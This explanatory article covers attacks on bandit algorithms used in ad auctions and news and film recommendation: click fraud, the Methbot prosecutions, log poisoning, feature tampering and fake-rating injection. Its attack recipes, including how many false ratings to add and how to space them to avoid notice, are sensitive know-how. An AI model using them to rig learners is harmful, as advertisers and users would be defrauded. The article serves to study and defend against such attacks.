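*Offline-to-Online Creative Optimization with Generative Models and Adaptive Testing* (Lee, Samson and colleagues, 2026) describes tests at Meta that used Thompson sampling to choose between versions of a message. The largest test compared 50 versions of a promotional email, 10 written by people and 40 by a language model, sent to 5.1 million recipients in three batches. In the first batch, each version went to an equal number of recipients, and in later batches the versions that more people had opened went to more recipients. The best machine-written version had an open rate 45.1 per cent higher than that of the best human-written one. A model trained on earlier tests had ranked this winner 19th, and the version it ranked first finished 43rd.

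In simulations based on the results, the bandit method, Thompson sampling, was no better than an equal split at choosing a version. Both found one that beat the best human version, but over 100,000 emails Thompson sampling's regret was about 35 per cent of the equal split's. The result may not apply fully to display ads, because an email's sender decides who receives it, so a stranger cannot add responses at will as a visitor to a public web page can.

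### How a click enters the bill and the estimate

In a common kind of ad auction, the network multiplies each advertiser's bid per click by the ad's estimated click-through rate. The product is the most the advertiser can be expected to pay per display, and the ad with the highest product gets the space. If somebody clicks, the winner pays the runner-up's product divided by the winner's estimated rate, which is the lowest bid that would still have won.

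Suppose the runner-up's score is $0.015 per display. An advertiser with an estimated click rate of 2 per cent pays $0.015 / 0.02 = $0.75 a click. If false clicks raise the estimate to 3 per cent, the price drops to $0.50. Real visitors still click in 2 per cent of displays, so the ad now costs the advertiser $0.01 per display instead of $0.015. The advertiser has to pay for the false clicks, but then gets a discount on genuine ones until the estimate falls again.

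In *Click Fraud Resistant Methods for Learning Click-Through Rates* (2005), Immorlica, Jain and colleagues found that whether the discount exactly repays the loss depends on how the network estimates the click-through rate. They compared several methods that all converge on the true rate if clicks arrive at random and nobody interferes.

| Method | Estimated click-through rate | Do loss and discount cancel? |
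|---|---|---|
| Fixed time window | clicks in the last few hours, divided by displays in those hours | no |
| Fixed display window | clicks in the last y displays, divided by y | no |
| Fixed click window | x, divided by the number of displays since the x-th most recent click | yes |
| Exponential discounting | share of displays clicked, with older displays counting for less | not covered by the proof |

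In the simplest case of the fixed click window, x is 1. The estimate is then 1 divided by the number of displays since the last click, and a click costs $0.015 times that number. If a genuine click comes every 50 displays, each one costs $0.75. If a fraudster loads the page once after ten unclicked displays and clicks the ad, the false click costs the advertiser $0.165 and restarts the count, so the next genuine click costs $0.60. Together the two clicks cost $0.765, which is the original $0.75 plus $0.015 for the extra display.

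Immorlica and colleagues prove the same for every estimator that weights past displays only by how many clicks have come since. Let p be the runner-up's score and δ(j) the weight of the displays that lie j clicks back. The price of a click is p times a weighted average of the recent gaps between clicks. Each display therefore adds p × δ(1) / (δ(1) + δ(2) + …) to the price of the next click, p × δ(2) / (δ(1) + δ(2) + …) to the price of the one after, and so on. These amounts add up to p over all later clicks, so each display ends up costing the advertiser p, however many clicks follow and whoever makes them.

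The sums are incomplete for displays near the start and end of the period, but if the weights shrink fast enough, the error per display tends to zero as the period grows. This result holds even against a fraudster who knows every future click. A false click then does no more damage than a false display would on a network that charges by the display. At a click-through rate of 1 per cent and a dollar a click, a fraudster would need 100 million false displays, instead of a million false clicks, to add a million dollars to an advertiser's bill.

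A fixed display window gives no such protection, because the estimate lags behind the clicks and a fraudster can exploit the lag. In the attack that Immorlica and colleagues analyse, a share ε of all displays is fake. The fraudster clicks all the fake displays for the length of one window, none for the length of the next, and repeats. If real visitors click at a rate λ, the advertiser's average payment per display is about

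p × (1/α + ½) × ln(1 + α), where α = ε / ((1 − ε)λ)

and this always exceeds p. With p = $0.015, λ = 2 per cent and one display in a hundred fake, the price of a click swings between about $0.50 and $0.76. A low estimate raises the price by more than an equally large error in the other direction lowers it, so the swings don't cancel out. The overcharge is only 1.4 per cent in this case, but it reaches 28 per cent if one display in ten is fake. A similar attack works against a fixed time window.

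The theorem covers a single ad space that the same advertiser keeps winning while the runner-up's score stays the same, so it doesn't apply to a fraudster who wants to change the winner. Suppose the advertiser in the example bids $1 and has 20 clicks in 1,000 displays, which gives it a score of $0.020 against the rival's $0.015. If the network averages over all displays so far, 334 false displays without a click would push the estimate below 1.5 per cent, and the rival would take the space. As the estimate fell, the advertiser would also pay more for each genuine click. A click-based estimator doesn't prevent this, since every unclicked display lengthens the current gap and lowers the estimate.

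The one-slot model also omits pages with several ad spaces. On those pages, an inflated estimate can move an ad to a more visible position and bring it more genuine clicks, which benefits the advertiser in addition to the discount.

### Who gains from false traffic

A website owner who receives a share of what advertisers pay has a reason to click the ads on their own pages. Any change this causes in the network's estimates is a side effect, and in the auction above it works against the owner, because a higher estimate lowers the price of later clicks.

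A rival advertiser may click on a competitor's ad to use up its budget, which removes the ad for the day. The rival could also load the ad many times without clicking, to lower its estimated click-through rate. An advertiser who clicks its own ad pays for the false clicks but gets a better rank and a lower price. Only the last two target the learner, as the theoretical attacks do, while the best-documented prosecutions concern revenue.

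In one such case, the U.S. Department of Justice announced charges against eight men over two schemes known as Methbot and 3ve (*Two International Cybercriminal Rings Dismantled and Eight Defendants Indicted*, 2018). The charges included wire fraud, computer intrusion and money laundering, and the department put the losses at tens of millions of dollars. Aleksandr Zhukov ran Methbot from September 2014 to December 2016 behind a supposed ad network called Media Methane. According to the department, other ad networks paid Media Methane to place advertisements.

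The indictment alleged that the group used 1,900 servers to load ads on more than 5,000 fabricated websites, CyberScoop reported. The group leased some 650,000 internet addresses to make billions of automated visits seem to come from ordinary people. The 3ve scheme used a botnet, a collection of other people's computers controlled by malicious software. In that investigation, the FBI searched 89 servers at 11 American providers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and two of the defendants pleaded guilty. In 2021 a jury convicted Zhukov on four counts after a three-week trial, according to the department's *Russian Cybercriminal Convicted of Defrauding American Companies of Millions of Dollars*. He received a ten-year prison sentence for a fraud of more than $7 million.

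To convict him, prosecutors had to prove that he took money by deceit, but not that any ad-selection system had changed its estimates, so the verdict is no evidence that one did. The likely effect on such a system isn't obvious. Automated visits that never click lower an ad's measured click-through rate, but if they make up the same share of every ad's displays, all the rates fall in proportion and the ranking does not change.

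The dispute between Criteo and SteelHouse was about credit for sales. Both companies sold ads that follow shoppers after they leave a retailer's website, and retailers often credit a sale to the company whose ad the buyer clicked last. In June 2016 Criteo filed a complaint in a federal court in California, accusing SteelHouse of counterfeiting clicks to get credit for visits and purchases it had not brought about. SteelHouse denied this and countersued, and the companies settled later that year, before a trial. The alleged fraud, if it occurred, affected retailers' decisions about which supplier to pay. A retailer that automatically moved its budget based on such figures would be a learner with falsified rewards, but the lawsuit did not establish that this had happened.

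### Real users who did not mean to click

False clicks can also come from real people with ordinary phones. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Ad Networks Misbehave*, studied splash ads, which fill the screen while an app is starting. Some of them open the advertiser's page when the user shakes the phone. The ad network's code reads the motion sensors and reports each opening to the network as an interaction the advertiser pays for. If the network sets the threshold low enough, walking or picking up the phone counts as a shake. In one popular Chinese app for finding wireless networks, the advertiser's page opened while the phone lay still on a table.

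Such ads are hard to catch because the networks' code withholds them from devices that look like test devices. Wu and colleagues built simulated phones with the technical profile of a real handset and a plausible history of contacts, installed apps and daily use. They tested the system on 100 apps in which people had already confirmed unintended openings on real phones. It reproduced them in 18 apps without the history of use and in 96 with it.

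They then ran 31,823 apps from four Chinese app markets for 24 hours each, keeping the simulated motion below the limits that a Chinese national standard sets for a deliberate shake. Between 1.70 and 4.96 per cent of the apps, depending on the market, opened ads without any intentional action. In a random sample of 100 of these apps, the responsible code always belonged to an ad network rather than the app's developer.

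The financial evidence comes from a large, unnamed advertiser that had noticed inconsistencies in its sales figures. Two ad networks acknowledged the behaviour. One returned 4 million yuan (about $600,000), 18 per cent of what the advertiser had paid it over the period. Wu and colleagues caution that their results cover only Android splash ads in China, and that they had no access to billing records beyond this case. They also did not ask users whether the ads were a problem.

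The study did not examine how the networks choose ads, so it cannot show whether accidental openings changed any learner's estimates. They could, though in a different way from Methbot's unclicked displays. Suppose one advertiser bids $1 for an ad that people deliberately click 2 per cent of the time, and another bids $3 for an ad with a rate of 0.5 per cent. Their scores are $0.020 and $0.015, so the first ad wins. If the phone opens either ad by accident in a further 5 per cent of displays, the scores become $0.070 and $0.165, and the second ad wins although fewer people want it. Accidental openings now make up most of both click rates, so the higher bid decides the outcome, even if nobody intended it.

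### What filtering removes and what it costs

Independent figures for the share of advertising traffic that is false are hard to find. Wu and colleagues cite three industry sources for their statement that ad fraud is worse in China than elsewhere. Two, CHEQ and PPC Shield, sell protection against click fraud. The third, GroupM, buys advertising space for clients, and its estimate dates from 2019. Wu and colleagues' own percentages are shares of apps, and those apps may account for a much larger or smaller share of clicks.

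Companies that buy advertising can measure how a filter affects their own traffic. *Uncertainty Modeling for Multi-Objective RTA Interception with Distillation Acceleration* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter at JD.com, a Chinese online retailer whose advertising on other sites generates hundreds of billions of requests a day. The filter controls which requests reach the systems that select ads and learn from the results. For each request, it predicts whether the user will click, arrive at JD.com, add something to the basket and buy it, and it estimates how certain each prediction is. It blocks traffic that it predicts with high certainty will be worthless and lets traffic through when the predictions are uncertain.

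A company learns nothing more about users it has blocked, so letting doubtful traffic through serves the same purpose as exploration. Fraudsters can exploit this if the model cannot classify their traffic.

Purchases are so rare that the model's uncertainty about them closely tracked their predicted probability (correlation 0.93) and so added no information. Zhao and colleagues therefore use the model's uncertainty about clicks instead, which let more genuine buyers through in their offline tests. But this also makes the filter rely more on clicks, which fraudsters can fake much more easily than purchases.

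JD.com tested the new filter for seven days on 5 per cent of its live traffic, while a comparison group kept the existing filter. Both filters blocked the same share of requests, so the results measure the improvement over the old filter, not over having no filter.

| Measure | Change against the existing filter |
|---|---|
| Click fraud rate | −3.59% |
| Conversion rate | +4.01% |
| Cost of acquiring a customer | −0.26% |
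| Clicks | −3.78% |
| Daily active users | −4.11% |
| Daily users who converted | −0.72% |

All the changes are relative, so if 10 per cent of clicks were fraudulent under the old filter, about 9.6 per cent would be under the new one. The higher conversion rate doesn't mean that more people bought something. If JD.com calculates it as purchases per click, a 3.78 per cent fall in clicks with unchanged purchases would raise the rate by 3.9 per cent, nearly the whole increase.

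The last row of the table shows that the number of converted users fell by 0.72 per cent. Zhao and colleagues describe this number as essentially unchanged and accept the small loss in return for cleaner traffic. In a channel that brought in a million buyers a day, the same percentage fall would mean 7,200 fewer buyers a day. Some of the lost users who had not bought anything may also have been real people who would have bought something later, which a seven-day test could not measure. JD.com nevertheless extended the filter to all its traffic.

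## News recommendation at Yahoo and attacks through rewards and user data

In 2009 editors refreshed the pool of articles for Yahoo's front page hourly, so a system that chose among them had little time to learn what readers liked. Li, Chu, Langford and Schapire treated this choice as a contextual bandit problem in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*. The panel they studied, the Today Module, showed four articles and featured one with a large picture and a summary. The articles in the pool were the arms, and a click on the featured article was the reward.

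Yahoo also had information about its visitors' gender, age group, location and about 1,000 categories of past activity on its sites. Li and colleagues condensed this into six numbers per visitor. Five of them, which add up to 1, measure how closely the visitor resembles each of five groups of readers with similar tastes. The sixth is always 1, which lets the model learn how popular an article is with everybody.

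### The LinUCB rule

For each article, LinUCB calculates

score = xᵀθ + α√(xᵀA⁻¹x)

and features the article with the highest score. Here x is the visitor's list of six numbers, and θ is a list of six coefficients for the article. Multiplying each number by its coefficient and adding the products gives xᵀθ, the predicted click rate. The second term is the margin for uncertainty. It depends on A, a six-by-six matrix that summarises which visitors have seen the article so far, and it is large when few of them resembled the present one. The constant α sets how much the margin counts.

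The coefficients θ come from ridge regression, which fits a linear model and keeps its predictions close to zero while data are scarce. The matrix A starts as the identity and grows by xxᵀ each time the site features the article. The coefficients are θ = A⁻¹b, where b is the sum of the lists x of all visitors who clicked the article.

A simplified case with two groups of readers and no constant illustrates the rule. Suppose 99 readers in the first group saw an article and 5 clicked, while 24 in the second group saw it and 3 clicked. The predicted click rates are 5/100 = 0.05 and 3/25 = 0.12. With α = 0.2, the margins are 0.2/√100 = 0.02 and 0.2/√25 = 0.04, so the article scores 0.07 for the first group and 0.16 for the second. A reader who belongs half to each group gets a predicted click rate of 0.085, midway between the two, and a margin of about 0.022.

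In the simpler version of LinUCB, each article has its own coefficients, so clicks on one article do not affect predictions for another. A hybrid version adds coefficients that all articles share, so it can use a new article's topic to estimate how often users will click on it.

### Testing the rule on recorded visits

Yahoo could test new rules on a log of past visits, despite the gaps in any such log, because it had featured articles at random in a sample of page views. In the *replay* method, the algorithm under test goes through these visits in order and picks an article for each. If its pick matches the article the visitor saw, the algorithm receives the recorded result and learns from it. If not, the researchers discard the visit.

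With 20 articles in the pool, one visit in 20 would count on average, so 36 million visits would leave about 1.8 million. Visits match at random, so the kept visits are a fair sample. Li and colleagues prove that a replay and a live run have the same distribution of outcomes, provided that visits are independent and readers' behaviour stays the same. The second condition is a strong assumption for news. *Unbiased Offline Evaluation of Contextual-bandit-based News Article Recommendation Algorithms* (2010) uses random traffic from the same panel.

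Li and colleagues tuned each algorithm on 4.7 million visits from 1 May 2009 and compared the algorithms on about 36 million visits from 3 to 9 May. They kept Yahoo's actual click rates secret, reporting only multiples of the rate for random choice.

| Rule | Click rate, learning from all the data | Click rate, learning from 1% of the data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, no user data | 1.596 | 1.234 |
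| UCB, no user data | 1.594 | 1.354 |
| UCB run separately in five groups | 1.781 | 1.398 |
| LinUCB, separate coefficients | 1.795 | 1.382 |
| LinUCB, hybrid | 1.730 | 1.482 |

The study's main result was a 12.5 per cent rise in clicks, from 1.596 to 1.795. Most of that gain came from knowing which of the five groups a reader was in, since running plain UCB separately in each group raised clicks by 11.6 per cent. The hybrid version performed best when data were scarce, with a 20.1 per cent gain over epsilon-greedy.

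These figures are for a set-up in which the algorithm learns from one part of the traffic (the learning bucket) and the site uses the algorithm's estimates to choose articles for the rest. Only clicks in the learning bucket can corrupt the estimates. This doesn't protect against false clicks by itself, because a random split reduces genuine and false clicks in the same proportion.

### One record's path through MSN's system

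Microsoft built a general system for contextual bandits, the Decision Service, and used it to choose stories for the MSN homepage. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (Agarwal, Bird and colleagues, 2016) reports a live test in which it raised the click-through rate of one part of the page by more than 25 per cent over the editors' ordering during two weeks. In another part, with ten times the traffic, the gain was 5.3 per cent. MSN then made the system its default for logged-in users, and it handled thousands of requests a second.

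Agarwal and colleagues were concerned with accidental data errors rather than attacks, but we can work out from their design who could tamper with a record at each stage.

| Stage | What happens | Who could alter the record |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | A server reads the reader's features and picks an article, at random in 33 per cent of cases | anyone who can change the features before the server reads them |
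| Logging | The server sends off the features, the choice and its probability under a unique key | staff or intruders on the server or the message queue |
| Click | The reader's browser reports the click with the same key | the reader, or software that controls the browser |
| Join | A service waits 10 minutes, matches clicks to choices by key and enters a default reward, such as 0, where no click has arrived | staff or intruders with access to the service, or anyone who can hold up a click report |
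| Retraining | The learner updates its model, and the servers receive a new one every 5 minutes | anyone who can write to the joined records or the model store |

The system logs the probability of each choice so that it can use one set of records to estimate how any other selection rule would have done. It takes the records where the other rule would have picked the same article, divides each reward by the logged probability, adds up the results, and divides by the total number of records. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to rewards from articles that had a small chance of appearing, which makes up for how rarely they were shown.

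The logged probability also determines how much a false click counts. With 20 articles in the pool, the current favourite appears with probability 0.67 + 0.33/20 = 0.6865, and each of the others with probability 0.0165. A click on the favourite therefore counts as about 1.5 clicks in the estimate, and a click on any other article as about 61. A dishonest reader gains nothing from this on average, because it takes about 61 visits to be shown a particular non-favourite article. But an intruder who can edit the joined records can add false clicks directly to those with the lowest probabilities, where each has about 42 times the effect of a false click on the favourite.

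Agarwal and colleagues deliberately damaged a day's MSN records to reproduce faults they had met in practice. They then compared the click rate the system predicted from those records with the rate on undamaged test data. With undamaged records, the two rates agreed within 5 per cent. When the researchers overwrote the logged choice in 10 per cent of records but left the probabilities unchanged, the prediction was three times too high. Replacing the browsing history with default values in 20 per cent of records made it 1.2 times too high. The operator's dashboard uses the same records, so it could show a healthy click rate while false records were making the system's choices worse.

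News changes so fast that a single attack may not last long. At MSN, a model trained on one day's data and not updated got 73 per cent of a fresh model's click rate the next day and 46 per cent the day after that. An attacker would probably have to falsify new records as new articles arrived.

### Editing the log before the update

*Data Poisoning Attacks in Contextual Bandits* (Ma, Jun and colleagues, 2018) describes a forerunner of Liu and Shroff's nightly attack, in which an intruder edits the day's log before the system learns from it. The attacker in the 2018 paper wants one kind of reader to see a particular article, knows the algorithm and the whole log, and can change any stored reward.

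The attacker looks for the changes to the rewards, with the smallest sum of squares, that put the target article's score for that reader at least a small margin above every other article's. Ordinary software can solve this problem. Clicks have to be 0 or 1, so the attacker first lets the altered rewards take any value between 0 and 1, then rounds them and checks that the target article still has the highest score.

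Ma and colleagues tested the attack on Yahoo's log from the morning of 1 May 2009, when the pool held the same 20 articles for about three hours. The learner was OFUL, a relative of LinUCB with a different margin for uncertainty, and it learned from 8,000 visits. They targeted three lists of user features, one common, one less common and one rare, and in each case promoted the article with the lowest score for that reader. They used another 163,667 visits to measure the side effects.

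| Targeted user features | Appearances in the test visits | Rewards changed, out of 8,000 | Test visits in which the chosen article changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most frequent | 5,508 | 82 | 53.9% |
| Middle | 106 | 9 | 7.5% |
| Least frequent | 1 | 19 | 50.4% |

All three attacks succeeded, and every change added a click on the target article where the log had none. The advice from the 2018 experiment was to lower the rewards of rival articles instead, but most rewards in a click log are already zero, so few can be lowered.

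The attack requires write access to the site's stored data, which an employee or a successful intruder might have. The attacker in this study chooses which records to change after seeing all of them, so the nine false clicks could not come from an ordinary visitor, who cannot go back and click on a page that somebody else saw. The experiment covers a single update on one morning's data, so it doesn't show how long the target would have stayed on the page once genuine readers ignored it.

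Ma and colleagues also worked out which readers are safe from this attack. A reader is safe only if their feature vector is at right angles to those of everyone who has seen either the target or some rival article, and the rival's margin for uncertainty exceeds the target's by enough. Stored rewards then affect neither prediction, so the attacker can't close the gap. This rarely happens once a site has plenty of data, so a longer log can make more readers open to attack.

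### Why false clicks from one group reach another

The attack on the rarest reader affected half of all test visits, although that reader appeared in only one of them. This happened because the linear model uses one list of coefficients per article for all readers, so an attacker cannot change the prediction for one reader without also changing it for others.

A list of numbers can be drawn as an arrow. The predicted click rate is high when the article's arrow and the reader's arrow point in similar directions. A false click on a new article turns the article's arrow towards that of the reader who supplied the click. The prediction then rises for every reader whose arrow is at less than a right angle to that reader's, stays the same at exactly a right angle, and falls at a wider angle.

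In Yahoo's model, no two readers' lists of numbers are at right angles, because the sixth number in every list is the constant 1. A reader who belongs wholly to the first group has the list (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and one who belongs wholly to the second has (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The angle between these lists is 60 degrees. If the first reader is the only person who has seen a new article and clicks it, ridge regression gives coefficients equal to one third of that reader's list. The model then predicts a click rate of 2/3 for the first group and 1/3 for the second, although it has no data from the second group.

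As genuine results arrive from both groups, the regression separates the two groups, and a false click mainly affects readers who belong partly to the group it came from. In Ma and colleagues' experiment, 8,000 visits would give each of the 20 articles about 400 displays if they were evenly spread. The attacks on the most and least frequent readers promoted the same article and changed overlapping sets of records, which helps explain why their side effects were so similar.

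An attack's side effects on other readers can expose it, since an operator may notice if half the audience suddenly gets a different story. But in simulations with five arms, the median share of users affected fell from 43.5 to 3.5 per cent as the number of features rose. More detailed user profiles may therefore make an attack on one kind of reader harder to detect.

### Problems that resist cheap attacks

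Articles can also share coefficients, as they partly do in Yahoo's hybrid model, and this can make an attack harder. In *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, Wang, Xu and Wang (2021) studied a bandit in which every arm has fixed features and all arms share one list of coefficients, so a false reward for one arm changes the predictions for the others. Their main example has three arms with two features each, which might represent the political slant and newsworthiness of three articles.

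| Article | Slant | Newsworthiness | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (target) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| C | −1 | 2 | 1 |

Both true coefficients are 1, so the true reward is the sum of the two features. The rewards could be clicks per hundred displays.

The attacker wants the learner to choose A in nearly every round while keeping the total change to rewards sublinear in the number of rounds, and so must leave almost all of A's rewards unchanged. The learner infers from these genuine rewards that the coefficient for newsworthiness is 1. The attacker can still falsify the coefficient for slant, s, so that B appears to be worth 2 + s and C appears to be worth 2 − s. Lowering B's apparent value raises C's, so at least one of them always appears to be worth 2 or more, which is at least twice as much as A.

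If the editors removed C, the attacker could set s to −2, so that B appeared worth nothing and A looked best. In general, Wang and colleagues prove that an attack that needs little manipulation is possible exactly when some list of false coefficients, within the model's size limit, leaves the target's expected reward unchanged and puts every other arm's below it. A bandit without features always meets this condition, because the attacker can lower each arm's reward separately.

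When the condition fails, LinUCB is guaranteed to resist every attack whose total manipulation grows sublinearly with the number of rounds, but other algorithms may not. The guarantee does not cover an attacker who falsifies a fixed share of all rounds. A news site could hardly rely on this protection, because it depends on which articles are in the pool and may disappear at the next hourly refresh. Where a sublinear attack exists, Wang and colleagues' method finds and carries it out without knowing the true coefficients, even against a linear algorithm designed to tolerate corruption.

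### Altering rewards and user data in transit

When LinUCB keeps separate coefficients for each article, false rewards for one article do not raise the estimates for another, so an attacker can lower the estimates for several articles at once. *Adversarial Attacks on Linear Contextual Bandits*, by Garcelon, Rozière and colleagues, describes an attack that exploits this. The attacker sits between the site and its readers and replaces the reward for every article except the target with random noise that averages zero. The rewards that reach the learner are then consistent with the target being the best choice for every reader.

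They tested this attack and a variant that lowers rewards by smaller amounts against four algorithms over a million rounds. In simulated problems, the algorithms chose the target in more than 97.8 per cent of rounds on average. On film ratings from MovieLens and joke ratings from Jester, the average was above 94 per cent. The worst result was 77 per cent, for a contextual version of Thompson sampling.

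A second attack alters the reader's features instead of the rewards, multiplying them by a constant whenever the learner is about to choose a non-target arm. Suppose readers with certain features click an article 6 per cent of the time. If the attacker multiplies those features by ten, the learner estimates the article's coefficients at a tenth of their true size and predicts a click rate of 0.6 per cent for the next such reader whose features are unaltered.

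When 30 per cent of the arms were acceptable targets, LinUCB chose one of them in 27 to 31 per cent of rounds without an attack and in more than 98 per cent under attack. The attack worked almost as well against Thompson sampling on the ratings data, but on the simulated data it raised the share only from 27 to 31 per cent. The attacker has to know what the learner is about to choose, which is harder with Thompson sampling because its choices are partly random. Yahoo could also have caught this attack by checking that five of each reader's numbers added up to 1, as they should.

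Garcelon and colleagues doubt that an attacker could often hold this position, because encryption and authentication usually protect such traffic. They therefore consider a more limited attacker, one who has infected one person's device with malware and can alter the cookies or browsing history that the site reads. On each visit, the attacker looks for the smallest change to that person's features that will make the site choose a target arm.

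The attack disguises the user as someone to whom the site would already show the target, so it fails if no such user is possible. In tests with 100 possible users, the full version of the attack made LinUCB choose a target on 88 per cent of the infected user's visits in the simulated data and on more than 99.9 per cent in the two ratings datasets. A faster approximation reached only 4 per cent on MovieLens. The total change grew linearly with the number of visits because the attacker had to repeat the disguise each time. Malware could give an outsider control of the device, but calculating the disguise also requires the learner's internal parameters, which the operator would normally keep secret.

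Telikani and Gandomi (2026), in *An Adversarial Nested Bandit Approach for Neural Contextual Bandits*, remove that last requirement. The learners they attack use neural networks to predict rewards, and the attacker never sees the rewards or the networks. The attacker observes which choice the learner makes in each context, builds an imitation of the learner, and uses it to find small changes that should mislead the real one. It also weighs the chance of success against the risk of detection and saves its attacks for promising rounds.

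The tests used MovieLens, reviews from the business directory Yelp, and Disin, a dataset from research on fake news. With 200 attacks in 5,000 rounds, a learner designed to resist corruption had an average regret of 673, which Telikani and Gandomi report is 2.8 times the regret caused by earlier attacks. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, as their theory assumes, the attacked rounds can account for at most 200 of that regret. The rest must have come from the other rounds, through the learner's normal exploration or lasting damage to its model. On the Yelp data, 79 per cent of attacks on an ordinary neural version of UCB succeeded, compared with 53 per cent on the corruption-resistant one.

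Telikani and Gandomi call their attacker "black-box" because it cannot see inside the learner, but it must still read and change the features of every option before the learner chooses. For this reason, they consider changing contexts the hardest kind of attack to carry out. At MSN, the attacker would need access to the servers or to the databases that supply user features. An ordinary reader can change only their own profile, by clicking on different topics, and an outsider who wants more influence has to create more accounts.

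## Fake ratings injected into a recommender, a 2025 experiment

Zeng and colleagues designed their 2025 attack for an outsider with fake accounts who can add valid ratings but cannot change genuine ones. The attacker gives the lowest possible rating to the arms competing with the target and does not alter the target's record. To decide when to act and how many fake ratings to add, the attacker needs to know how often the site has shown each arm and the arm's average rating.

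### Why a film that disappears stays away

Suppose the arms are films and the site uses the same version of UCB as in the 2018 experiment. A film's margin for uncertainty in round t is then 3σ√(ln t / N), where N is the number of ratings the film has. If a batch of bad ratings pushes a film's score below the target's, the site stops showing that film. The film then gets no genuine ratings to correct its average, so the average and N stay as the attacker left them, and the score rises only as ln t slowly grows.

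Zeng and colleagues calculate how long the attack keeps a rival film from being recommended. The attacker picks a margin δ₀ and lowers the rival's average to at least 3σδ₀ below a cautious estimate of the target's. The rival cannot be recommended again until its margin for uncertainty has grown to 3σδ₀, which happens around round e^(N × δ₀²), where N is the number of ratings it has on record. With δ₀ = 0.1, a film with 500 ratings could return after round 148, one with 1,000 after round 22,000, and one with 1,152 after round 100,000. False ratings count towards N, so they lower the film's average and also reduce the learner's uncertainty about it.

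The argument also applies to Thompson sampling, epsilon-greedy and any other rule that shows an arm that keeps trailing only a limited number of times. Epsilon-greedy's random picks still collect some genuine ratings, so the attacker has to plant enough false ones in advance to outweigh them.

Suppression is weaker if people also rate films the site did not recommend, perhaps after finding them through a search. Zeng and colleagues note that if such ratings arrive at a steady rate, the number of fake ratings the attack needs may grow in proportion to the length of the run.

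### How many false ratings it takes

The number of false ratings for one rival follows from arithmetic on averages:

N × (rival's average − L) / (L − lowest rating)

The attacker must lower the rival's average to L, which equals the target's average minus 2β minus 3σδ₀, where β is the allowance for chance from the 2018 attack. The attacker waits until the site has shown the rival ln T / δ₀² times.

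This example uses ten films, 100,000 rounds, σ = ½, a failure risk δ of 0.05 and δ₀ = 0.1. Ratings run from 0 to 1, and the average is 0.7 for the rival and 0.5 for the target. The attacker waits until the site has shown the rival 1,152 times, and we assume it has shown the target equally often. This gives β = 0.0945 and L = 0.5 − 0.189 − 0.15 = 0.161. Lowering the rival's average to L takes about 3,860 ratings of 0. Doing the same to nine rivals with the same record takes about 35,000, more than a third of the run.

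The total barely grows as the run gets longer:

| Rounds | Displays before the attack | False ratings per rival | False ratings for nine rivals | Share of the run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1,152 | 3,859 | 34,731 | 35% |
| 1,000,000 | 1,382 | 4,119 | 37,071 | 3.7% |
| 100,000,000 | 1,843 | 4,701 | 42,309 | 0.04% |

The number of false ratings clearly grows sublinearly, but tens of thousands are still a lot of work. If each account can rate a film only once, the attacker in the first row needs 3,859 accounts, each rating all nine rivals.

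The count varies widely with the parameters. The attacker needs about 1,940 false ratings per rival if the target's average is 0.6, and about 12,100 if it is 0.4. At 0.3, L falls below zero and no number of zero ratings is enough. Zeng and colleagues suggest mixing in some better ratings to make the false ones look natural, but if one false rating in ten is a 1, the count in the original example rises from 3,860 to about 10,200.

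The formula gives a sufficient number of false ratings but not the minimum, because it ignores how those ratings shrink the rival's margin for uncertainty. If the calculation includes that effect and keeps the same allowance for chance in the target's average, about 2,400 false ratings per rival would be enough.

In another respect, the example makes the attack look easier than it would be. UCB shows weaker films less often, so by the time nine rivals averaging 0.7 had 1,152 displays each, it would have shown the target only about 190 times. The allowance for chance would then be large enough to push L below zero. Even after 100,000 undisturbed rounds, the target would have only about 420 displays. With 400 displays of the target and 1,152 of each rival, the attacker would need about 16,300 false ratings per rival under the formula, or 147,000 for all nine, which is more than the number of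 rounds in the entire run.

The general theorem in the 2025 study is even harder to apply to ratings. It assumes that the lowest allowed reward is below the target's mean by more than 3σδ₀ plus three times the value of β after a single display. With the numbers above, the gap would have to exceed 5.5, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack can still succeed on such a scale, but only after the site has shown the target often enough for β to shrink.

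### Spreading the ratings over time

Adding 3,860 bad ratings for one film all at once would probably attract attention, so Zeng and colleagues describe a version in which the attacker adds a limited number of false records at a time and then waits. Each batch must keep the recommender from showing the film until the next batch arrives. Because the film gets no genuine ratings in the meantime to offset the false ones, the batches accumulate.

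With batches of five, the example requires 772 batches for each rival. About 88,500 of the 100,000 rounds remain when the attack begins, so each rival would get a batch roughly every 115 rounds. False records would make up 39 per cent of everything the site received from then on. Spacing out the batches hides the bursts but does not reduce the total number of false records, and an operator could still notice the change by comparing a film's ratings over a month with its earlier ones.

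The guarantee for the spaced version also holds only if the first batch pushes the rival's score below the target's. Five zeros would lower the average of a film with 1,152 ratings only from 0.700 to 0.697. The guarantee therefore does not cover this example, and the site might keep showing the film while the batches arrived.

### The test on film ratings

Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on ten films from MovieLens, with the least popular as the target. They simulated viewers by drawing a 1 or a 0 each time the learner showed a film, with the film's mean rating in the data as the probability of a 1. Runs contained up to a million records, genuine and false combined, and they repeated each run length 20 times. The spaced version of the attack added at most ten false records at a time.

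At a million records, UCB chose the target 99.68 per cent of the time under both versions of the attack. No rival appeared again after its first batch. With the study's δ₀ of 0.2, the attacker waits until each of the nine rivals has been displayed 346 times, which makes 3,114 displays, or 0.31 per cent of a million. Nearly all the displays that went to rivals therefore came before the attack began.

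For comparison, the researchers added the same false ratings at random times, and UCB then chose the target only 0.02 per cent of the time. A false rating has less effect when it arrives late, because the rival has collected more genuine ratings by then. This comparison is the most informative result of the test because it separates the effect of timing from that of volume.

The test conditions probably favoured the attacker. If the lowest rating was 0, the formula works with these settings only when the target's average rating is above about 0.62, so most viewers must have liked even the least popular film. The formula then requires at least 5,200 false ratings in total, about half a per cent of a million records. This supports the researchers' description of the false data as sparse, but only for a run of that length.

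In a second test, on Thompson sampling, an average of 17.65 false records was enough to make the learner choose the target 99.99 per cent of the time. This result has little bearing on film ratings. The genuine rewards had a tenth of the noise, with means between 0.45 and 0.9, and the study's formula for Thompson sampling works in this case only if false rewards can go below −1.7, which is far outside the range of ratings a viewer can give.

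### When the target is unpopular

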